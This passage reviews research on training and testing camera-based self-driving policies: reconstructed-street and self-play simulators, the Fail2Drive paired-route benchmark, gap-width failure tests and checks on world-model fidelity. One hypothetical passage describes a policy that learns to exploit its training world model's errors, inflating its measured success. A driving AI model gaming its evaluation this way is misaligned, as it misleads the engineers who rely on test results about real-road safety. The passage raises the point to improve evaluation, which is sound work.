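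Bansal and colleagues could redraw their overhead picture from any position with almost no effort, but a camera policy needs a new photograph from each position. They also expected merging and other interactive situations to require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### Driving through reconstructed streets

3D Gaussian splatting can provide those photographs. It represents a street as many soft, semi-transparent colored blobs. An optimizer adjusts each blob's position, shape, color and opacity until images drawn from the recorded camera positions match the recorded ones. A program can then draw the street from other positions. AlpaSim and HUGSIM, the simulators in which Gao and colleagues tested turns, both work this way.

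comma.ai's reprojective simulator redraws one frame at a time, so it has to keep the car near where the human was at that moment. A splatted scene combines the whole drive, and image quality depends mainly on the distance from the recorded path. A policy that brakes and falls 10 m behind the human but stays on the same line should still receive good images. To the side, the limit is still about 4 m.

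Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used such a simulator to generate mistakes. They call it a world model, but it doesn't learn what an action leads to: a vehicle model moves the car and the reconstruction supplies the view. Their procedure starts from a recorded state and runs as follows:

1. An existing policy plans a path, and the program alters it at random by rotating it up to 10°, warping it and adding noise.
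2. The simulator drives the altered plans, draws the new camera images and scores each result with fixed rules.
3. The program continues only the highest-scoring candidates, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.
4. A rollout ends when the car is too far from the recorded path or its reward is too low.

Step 4 limits the distance from the path because images far from it contain flaws, and a policy trained on them would learn to respond to those flaws. But this limit also removes the large deviations that a recovering policy might most need to practise on. The reward limit similarly removes some of the worst outcomes.

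Lin and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train two networks on the remaining data. The first, an adapter, proposes corrections to the policy's plan. The second, a value model, estimates how well each corrected plan would turn out over several steps, with separate scores for route progress, lane position, collisions and speed. In the car, the adapter makes 20 proposals and the value model picks one.

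The table shows the HUGSIM driving scores of three existing policies before and after adaptation. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and multiplies route completion by a combination of safety and comfort.

| Policy | Scenes used to make the training data | 70 scenes in another city | 10 scenes with aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 22.2 → 60.9 | 4.5 → 70.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 29.3 → 61.2 | 16.0 → 74.7 |
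| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 41.9 → 57.0 | 24.2 → 56.3 |

The first column of scores is the least informative about new situations because the training data came from the same scenes. The second is more convincing and shows only a small loss from the change of city. That city was new to the two added networks, but UniAD and VAD had been trained on recordings from both cities. In the last column, two of the adapted policies did better than in ordinary traffic, which is odd because those scenes were meant to be harder. With only ten scenes, these gains are uncertain.

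Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing among plans at run time. When Lin and colleagues left out the adapter for UniAD, the value model alone scored 60.9 in the other city, the same as the full system. The adapter helped more with the aggressive drivers, raising route completion by about 20%. A policy trained directly on the safe parts of the same generated data scored 34.6 in the other city. The simulated mistakes were evidently more useful for training a network to recognize bad plans than for training a policy to drive.

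### Learning from the policy's own rollouts

Two other groups changed the policy itself, using reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) had a policy sample 64 plans at each step and drive the one closest to the human's path. If that plan was more than 3 m from the human's path, they blended it into that path. They then trained the policy on the resulting drives as if an expert had driven them. In 920 unseen scenes, the distance between incidents rose from 0.44 to 0.63 km, and the share of scenes with a collision fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. Training on human drives re-rendered in the same simulator raised the distance to only 0.50 km, so the rollouts contributed more than familiarity with rendered images.

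Some of the gain seems specific to the renderer. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also tested the policy in 75 scenes, each reconstructed with both Gaussian splatting and an older technique, neural radiance fields. Training raised the score from 0.28 to 0.75 km with Gaussian splatting and from 0.33 to 0.58 km with neural radiance fields. The uncertainty is large, at ±0.23 km on the best score, but the two kinds of reconstruction differ less from each other than Gaussian splatting differs from a real road.

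The method assumes that the human's path is still good from wherever the policy has taken the car. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPTED* that targets built this way are often poor or even unsafe. As in DAgger, they let the policy, the student, drive freely and query an expert from each position it reaches, but their expert is a second trained policy, the teacher, instead of a human. The teacher was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, using exact positions of the road and traffic.

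Da Col and colleagues tested two camera policies on 441 unseen scenes:

| Further training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Human drives redrawn in the simulator | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Recovery towards the human's path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Teacher's labels on the student's rollouts | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Of VaVAM's 33-point gain, 21 points came from training on redrawn human drives. These drives contain no mistakes, so that part of the gain is adaptation to external shift, meaning new streets and rendered images. Recovery from self-induced shift accounts for at most the other 12 points. Training LTFv6 on the same redrawn drives halved its score, and only training on rollouts improved it.

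LTFv6 left the road much less often after this training, but the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10% to 23%. The car also drove further, and Da Col and colleagues report that the distance between collisions stayed about the same. So the training corrected drift but did little to help this policy avoid other vehicles.

### Self-play in simplified simulators

Researchers separate learning to drive from learning to see because reinforcement learning becomes practical when it doesn't require rendering realistic images, as the teacher in OPTED shows. In a controlled experiment without images, Da Col and colleagues needed 6,800 nine-second episodes to bring a student to 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning took 6.2 million. At the speed they achieved with camera images in AlpaSim, training the student would take about 14 hours on their eight-GPU machine,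 and direct reinforcement learning would take about 530 days.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws the world from a driver's viewpoint in crude shapes, with boxes for vehicles and pedestrians, flat strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights. One GPU simulates about 50,000 vehicle steps a second, and the fastest version of the renderer is about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM's. Training has three stages.

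In the first stage, a small teacher network receives exact positions and learns by self-play, with copies of the same policy controlling all the vehicles. Random reward settings make some copies cautious and others aggressive. This stage takes 25 billion steps.

A student then learns from the crude images for 150 million steps. It also controls every vehicle, so other cars react to its mistakes. At each state, the program copies the simulation and lets the teacher drive on from there, and the student learns to match the teacher's path.

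Rowe and colleagues pair real photographs with crude drawings of the same moments. They freeze the network's planner and retrain its image encoder to produce the same features from a photograph as from its drawing. Without this feature matching, the HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

A version of the student that outputs a single path scored 18.6 when trained in Gigapixel by behavior cloning. It scored 30.1 with DAgger, in which it controlled only its own car, and 33.2 with self-play. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from its own mistakes, and a smaller part came from traffic that responds. Another version, which proposes 64 paths and chooses one, scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human recordings.

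In HUGSIM's hardest group of scenes, the human-trained network scored higher, 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast enough to escape aggressive vehicles, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. When the self-play policy collided, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, against 5.27 m/s for the human-trained network. A route score can easily fail to reflect that difference. The bigger limitation is that a world of boxes contains no debris, rain or unusual obstacles, so training in it can't prepare the policy for much external shift.

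*DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi, used much more computation for the teacher and none for simulating the student. The teacher trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours. If every rollout ran to its full 22 seconds, this would amount to about 330 years of driving. The worlds start from recorded scenes, but the teacher learns from rewards rather than from the human driver's actions. On nuPlan, a benchmark that replays and simulates recorded traffic, it outscored the recorded human driving in all six test settings.

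The camera student never drives during training. For each recorded moment, the teacher drives on from the human's position for a few seconds, and the student learns to predict that path from the real photographs. This avoids artificial images, but the student learns only from positions that a human reached. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers. In an experiment with a smaller network, replacing the human's path with the teacher's lowered the score from 93.9 to 93.6. Adding the teacher's paths to other destinations, which human recordings can't provide, raised it to 94.4.

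Xiaomi's team added 237,000 simulated scenes from SimScale, which Rowe and colleagues describe as recovery data, to its training data. On a harder NAVSIM test, the score for scenes starting off the human's path rose from 60.8 to 69.1, while the score for scenes starting from recorded positions fell from 84.1 to 82.3. In HUGSIM, where the model had not been trained, the score rose from 39.4 to 46.6. Even with a very capable teacher, the student evidently still needed to see views from off the human's path.

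The team also ran the teacher itself on a small fleet of cars, with separate networks supplying the positions of other vehicles. They used self-play only for that version, because self-play had helped little on nuPlan, where simple rules control the other cars. The report includes a video from the road but no numerical results.

### Realism, range, traffic and cost

| | View of the road | Distance from the recorded path | Other traffic | Seconds of driving per GPU-second |
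|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed recordings (ChauffeurNet) | overhead drawing | 0.5 m along each axis | as recorded | no rollouts |
| Reconstructed streets (OPTED) | close to a photograph | about 4 m sideways | as recorded | 0.15 |
| Simplified simulator (DriveZero's teacher) | none | no limit from images | rules or self-play | up to 1,400 |
| Learned video model (openpilot 0.11) | generated video | no fixed limit, but errors grow | generated with the scene | 2.4 |

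The figures in the last column are only rough, because OPTED's includes running a fairly large policy, the video model generates small images, and the hardware differs. They still show that redrawing a reconstructed street isn't necessarily faster than generating one. Each street also has to be reconstructed first.

The clearest weakness of the reconstructed scenes is their traffic. Replayed cars can't brake, so Garcia-Cobo and colleagues don't count collisions from behind. This is fair to the policy, but it means the score can't show whether the policy brakes without reason. *PerlAD* (2026) keeps recorded images for the policy and uses a learned model to predict how the surrounding vehicles respond. Performance improved notably as more of the training scenes contained responding traffic. The learned model is also a world model, but only of the traffic, not of the camera view.

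In self-play, every car reacts to the others, but copies of one policy may not behave like people. Learning from a self-play teacher also causes a problem, which arises in the reconstructed streets too when training there uses a teacher. A teacher that knows exact positions will brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but the student's camera shows no reason to brake. *LEAD* (2025) reduced such differences between expert and student in CARLA, and its policy scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 8 points above the previous best.

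### Comparisons with learned world models

The LEAD policy, trained on an expert program's recorded drives without a learned world model, scored 95. Crisp-Drive and MAPLE, which both train in latent rollouts, scored 84.1 and 88.3. The systems also differ in their experts, data and networks, so the gap is only weak evidence about world models. It does show that good demonstrations can matter more than the choice of training environment, at least in CARLA's familiar scenarios.

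The only direct comparison so far is by Goff and colleagues, who found that, within a few meters of the recorded path, driving policies learned to steer about equally well from a reprojective simulator and from generated video.

Popov and colleagues did not compare their latent method with training in reconstructed scenes. Rowe and colleagues cite that method but do not test it, and *DriveZero* mentions AdaWM and Raw2Drive but leaves them out of its result tables. No published study seems to have trained the same camera policy in a splatted street and in a learned world model, with equal GPU-hours for each, and then tested both versions in a third environment.

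## Testing driving policies under shift

Comparisons between two ways of training a policy depend on the test, and the usual tests measure different things. The most common one, used for MILE in 2022, has the policy drive in a town or in weather it never trained on. The policy's own drift also affects the score, and a new town differs from the training towns in lane widths, junctions and traffic all at once, so a lower score doesn't show which difference mattered. The *RAI Leaderboard*, a CARLA challenge, makes the comparison more controlled by running the same route in several weather conditions and keeping the worst score. It also divides the score under a disturbance by the score in normal driving, so a policy that scores 60 normally and 45 in its worst weather gets a ratio of 0.75.

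Pushing the car off course tests recovery more directly. The experimenter briefly overrides the steering, as Popov and colleagues did, or starts the car out of position, then checks whether the policy returns to its lane. The road is otherwise familiar, so a failure points to the car's position rather than a change in the environment. This test can't measure how often a policy goes off course on its own. A policy with memory may also respond differently to a sudden push than to a drift it built up over five seconds, because its recent images and actions differ.

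Simulators built from reconstructed street scenes can test how a policy trained on real camera images handles the results of its own errors in realistic surroundings. Their range is limited and their traffic is replayed. They also currently need too much computing for the many repeated runs that a precise test requires, according to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026).

Testing on real roads exposes a policy to the full range of external shift, including people who react to the car. However, testers cannot rerun the same moment with a different policy, and dangerous events are rare. For example, openpilot's engagement figures are a rough check on drift but a poor measure of crash risk.

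### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) tests driving policies on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, 219 m long on average. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA event or ordinary driving. The other has the same road, starting point and traffic, with one change, such as a deer crossing instead of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle. The changes come from 17 new scenario classes, which policies may not be trained on. Drift that a policy would produce on any road affects both routes, so much of it cancels out, and the difference in results mainly measures the effect of external shift.

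Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds. The models range from TCP, a small network with one front camera, to PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. A rule-based expert program, extended to handle the new scenarios, succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes and 97.0% of the ordinary ones, so the changed routes are solvable.

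A run counts as a success if the car finishes in time without an infraction. SimLingo, the camera-based policy that Zhong and colleagues later retrained, was run on 100 ordinary routes and 100 changed ones, with three seeds each. It succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary runs (238 of 300) and 55.0% of the changed ones (165 of 300), a fall of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms. The failure rate more than doubled, from 20.7% to 45.0%. If the runs were independent, each success rate would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

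The seven models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. Relative changes can be misleading when the starting points differ. TCP and HiP-AD both fell by about 20%, but TCP lost 7.7 points from 39.1%, while HiP-AD lost 14 points from 70.7%. In one category, UniAD's score rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore kept only the four strongest models for closer study: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They compared them by the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is zero if no run succeeds.

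| Category of change | Example | Average fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behavior | stop and wait at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Harmless distraction | roadworks in another lane | 4.4% |

The 53.6% figure isn't comparable to the 22.8% figure because it covers fewer models and uses a different score. The models were fairly good at braking for unfamiliar things and ignoring irrelevant ones, but much worse when the right action was rare in their training data.

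The paired scenarios are also less closely matched in the tests of unfamiliar behavior than in the other braking and steering tests. In those other tests the task stays the same, as when a deer replaces a pedestrian. But a fully blocked road is paired with the same road left clear, and a group of pedestrians walking in the lane is paired with an empty lane. The drop in performance therefore combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the effect of a harder task. The expert's results show that a program can handle the harder task, but its builders had extended it for exactly these scenarios.

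The most extreme case is a wall across the road. In four of the five versions, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0.0, which means that no run succeeded. SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and detects a flat surface regardless of the picture on it, but it didn't react either. The models also failed at the plain brick wall, so the photographs can't be the whole explanation.

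### Why a planner with true object positions also failed

PlanT 2.0 gets the positions of hay bales directly from the simulator, so it cannot fail to detect them. Its success rate still fell the most of the seven models, from 85.0% to 58.0%. On fully blocked roads, its harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, more than that of any of the other three strong models.

CARLA's standard roadworks have a large warning sign and a row of cones. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed them and left the sign blocking the lane, its score fell from 100 to 0. A single mailbox on the centerline also made it swerve as if it had reached a construction site, although the mailbox was not in its way. TransFuser++ relied on the sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed.

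In the training recordings, cones are present whenever the expert steers around roadworks. The rules "change lanes at a row of cones" and "change lanes if something occupies the lane" therefore give the same action in every example, and behavior cloning doesn't favor the second. Better perception doesn't help, because the network already locates the objects but has learned the wrong response to them.

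Practicing on its own mistakes wouldn't necessarily help the policy either. A world model trained on the same recordings will probably generate rollouts with the same cones in the same arrangement, so the policy would learn to recover from a bad approach to a familiar construction site. A reward for avoiding collisions could teach the more general rule, but only if some rollouts contain an obstacle without cones.

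### Later results on Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not describe any of the seven models as trained on world-model rollouts. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five newer policies, including its own. BLUE is a small network added to SimLingo that controls when the model writes out its reasoning before acting. TFv6 is the policy from *LEAD*.

| Policy | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Relative fall |
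|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

The best scores are much higher than in the first group, but the average relative fall is 22.0%, almost the same as before.

None of these five seems to have trained on world-model rollouts, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no published Fail2Drive result for any policy that did. Ling and colleagues include Raw2Drive, which uses reinforcement learning with world models, in their comparison on Bench2Drive but not on Fail2Drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues also run a public leaderboard that accepts outside entries, so it may include a result that no paper describes. The closest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' gain from recovery training, but they trained in CARLA rather than in a learned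 world model.

Other groups have improved results without retraining the policy. The runtime in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks plans against fixed rules and, if it rejects them all, searches for another maneuver, such as reversing to make room for a turn. All three policies tested with it did better on Fail2Drive, mostly because they collided less. In some runs, the car avoided a collision but then stayed stopped because the system found no acceptable way to continue.

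Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, also add driving skills and checks around a frozen policy and revise them after studying its failures. They made the last round of revisions on Fail2Drive itself, so their final result there is no longer a test on unseen scenarios, even though the policy's weights stayed the same. Their results are better evidence on Longest6, a set of 36 longer routes that they kept out of development, where SimLingo's driving score rose from 22 to 47.

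### Locating the point where a policy fails

Fail2Drive compares two conditions, so it can't locate the point between them where a policy begins to fail. In November 2026 Bulat and colleagues published a method for finding that point by changing one measured quantity in small steps. In one of their CARLA scenarios, two parked cars leave a gap, which they test at 12 widths from 3.64 m down to zero. The test car is 1.84 m wide, and allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, they count any gap under 2.30 m as blocked. At each width they estimate how often the policy attempts the gap and how often it gets through without touching anything. They report the width at which each rate crosses 50%.

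TFv6's attempt rate crossed 50% at a gap width of 2.82 m and its clean-pass rate at 2.84 m, so it mostly tried gaps it could manage. It stopped in all 12 runs at blocked widths. BridgeDrive, which scores higher on Fail2Drive, tried every width, including the closed road. It passed cleanly only at widths of about 2.90 m or more, and in one case it pushed a parked car 55 m down the road.

The usual driving score can favor a policy that drives through an obstruction over one that stops, because the added route completion can outweigh the collision penalty. At the widths where the road was blocked, SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2, while the policies that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Fail2Drive's success rate avoids this problem because any collision fails the run.

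Bulat and colleagues also found that an expert, which Gerstenecker and colleagues use to check that a scenario is solvable, can fail a solvable one. In a scenario with a vending machine that juts into the lane, the car always had at least 2.32 m of room, but the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from that expert's driving, also hit it every time. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36 runs.

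A simulated driving test can give different results when repeated with the same settings. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same random seed, including twice with the same command, and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. Because each run is only a sample, a difference between two single runs means little.

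The same method works on a warehouse robot. X-Mobility, a navigation policy that learns with the help of a world model, drove towards gaps between stacks of cartons while a neighboring aisle stayed open. The original version stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but got through only 11 of the 35 passable ones without contact. After further training on demonstrations from two other scenarios, it got through all 35 passable gaps but also drove into all 15 blocked ones. A test with only passable gaps would have shown only the improvement. Recovery training could have a similar side effect if it teaches a policy to keep going, so the test needs to include situations where the policy should stop.

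### Testing in the model that trained the policy

Testing a policy in the world model it was trained in is circular, because training can raise the score by exploiting the model's errors as well as by improving the driving. Suppose a policy's success rate is 80% on real roads and 82% in the model. During training, it learns to cut in front of lorries, which always brake in the model but not in reality. Its real success rate rises to 81%, but its rate in the model rises to 93%, so the test shows a gain of 11 points when the real gain is 1.

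Starting a test from new scenes doesn't fix errors in how the world model predicts what happens next. Xiaomi's test on unseen scenes has this limitation. Testing in a second world model is better, but that model may also underestimate danger if it was trained on the same careful driving.

Developers can check a world model by running the same policies in it and in a real or conventional simulated environment, then comparing success rates. In *WorldFailBench*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues examined whether similar success rates also mean similar failures, using robot manipulation tasks rather than driving. Five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks 50 times each in the RoboTwin simulator, then attempted the tasks in seven world models from matching starting conditions. People labeled each failure by type and by the stage of the task at which it happened.

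DW05 agreed best with the simulator on success rates, with a correlation of 0.597 across policies, but its correlation for the stage at which each policy failed was only 0.052. When Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator a second time, the correlations between the two sets of runs were 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stage. The world models also misjudged how often policies failed through bad planning or clumsy execution, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for the repeated simulator runs. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block. In one world model, that figure was 6% and most failures happened at the next placement, so an engineer who relied on it would try to fix the wrong skill.

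In the part of the study most relevant to recovery, Zhang and colleagues changed an object's position, angle or size in small steps and found 60 pairs of neighboring conditions where a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the same changes in seven world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the change was smaller in the world model than in the simulator. When a bottle was turned from −60° to −80°, for example, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

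Choosing pairs with large changes makes some underestimation likely, since a noisy prediction has more room to fall short of a large change than to exceed it. But repeated simulator runs reproduced the changes to within about 2 points on average, while the models' errors averaged 46 points or more. If driving world models behave the same way, a policy would seem to recover from a 1 m push about as often as from a 0.5 m push, even if on a real road it recovered from the smaller push and hit the kerb after the larger one. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for driving. Zhang and colleagues don't describe training the policies inside these world models, so if policies trained that way learned to exploit the models' errors, the effect would add to what they measured.

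### Driverless taxis, roadworks and standing water

External shift also causes problems in commercial service. The Chinese outlet 具身研习社 (2026) reports in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026. On high-speed roads, some of the cars might fail to recognize a closed construction zone, or might prioritize avoiding another hazard, and drive into the closed section without slowing down. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 cars because some did not avoid standing water.

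Both situations are ordinary and presumably occurred in the company's training and simulation. The difficulty is probably that a familiar hazard can appear in a new combination of speed, traffic and temporary signs. The numbers are counts of cars that might have the fault, not of how often it caused trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to compare the cars with human drivers.

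The two faults behind the construction-zone recall could cause the same accident. A car that doesn't recognize the closure has a perception problem, while a car that recognizes it and still drives in has a planning problem, as PlanT 2.0 did even with exact object positions. Neither fault can be traced to the training method from its description, so the recalls don't show that a world model failed.

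Fixing such a fault can also create another. 具身研习社 describes research by Feng Shuo at Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training makes a system safer in some scenarios and less safe in others. X-Mobility showed the same pattern when it lost the ability to stop. Tests of repaired software therefore have to repeat ordinary situations as well as the one that went wrong. The unchanged half of each Fail2Drive pair provides those ordinary situations.

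### An experiment that would settle more

No published experiment has yet combined the useful parts of these tests to measure what practice in a world model adds. Such an experiment would train two versions of one policy with the same architecture, recordings and total computing time. Both would learn to predict future states as a side task, but only one would also practice on the world model's rollouts of its own actions. This would isolate the effect of practice, which Popov and colleagues' comparison in Town02 could not do because it removed the world model, its loss term and the practice all at once. A third version that practices in a conventional simulator would show whether the benefit requires a learned model or comes from any on-policy training.

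Each version would then face pushes of increasing size, for example sideways offsets from 0 to 2 m in steps of 0.25 m, each with several heading errors. Before the test, the researchers would define recovery, such as a return to within 0.3 m of the lane center in five seconds without an infraction. As Bulat and colleagues do for gaps, they could fit a curve to the recovery rate:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(x − x\*)))

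Here x is the size of the push, x\* is the push from which the policy recovers half the time, and β sets how sharply the recovery rate falls around x\*. Suppose β is 5 per meter and x\* is 0.8 m without rollouts and 1.4 m with them. At a push of 1 m, the recovery rates would be 27% and 88%. At 0.25 m they would be 94% and nearly 100%, so testing only at that size could miss most of the difference.

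The researchers would apply the same pushes on both routes in each pair, which would separate the two kinds of shift. The numbers below are invented to show how the results would differ.

| Recovery rate | Ordinary route | Changed route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rollouts | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| With rollouts, possible result A | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| With rollouts, possible result B | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

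In result A, practice on rollouts helps the car recover but gives no added benefit in an unfamiliar scene. In result B, it also reduces the effect of the external change. Some of the changed routes should include a fully blocked road, so that a policy can't do well by always driving on.

These tests have to run in a simulator that played no part in the policy's training. If the world model learned from CARLA recordings, CARLA itself is acceptable, because its physics and traffic don't share the world model's prediction errors. If the world model learned from real recordings, reconstructed streets are a better choice, as long as the pushes stay within the range where the images are reliable. The simulator should also include places that neither the policy nor the world model has seen.

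A test needs about 290 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Fail2Drive has about that many, with 300 runs per model on each half of the pairs, though three runs on the same route aren't fully independent. More test runs can't remove the variation between training runs. If researchers train each version only once, a lucky initialization can look like an effect of the method, so they would need to train each one several times and report the spread of results.

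Testing would take less computing than training. Running all seven driving agents through Bulat and colleagues' scenarios took about 220 hours on one GPU. Popov and colleagues' CARLA training took 1,920 GPU-hours, so training each of the two versions five times at that scale would take about 19,000 GPU-hours.
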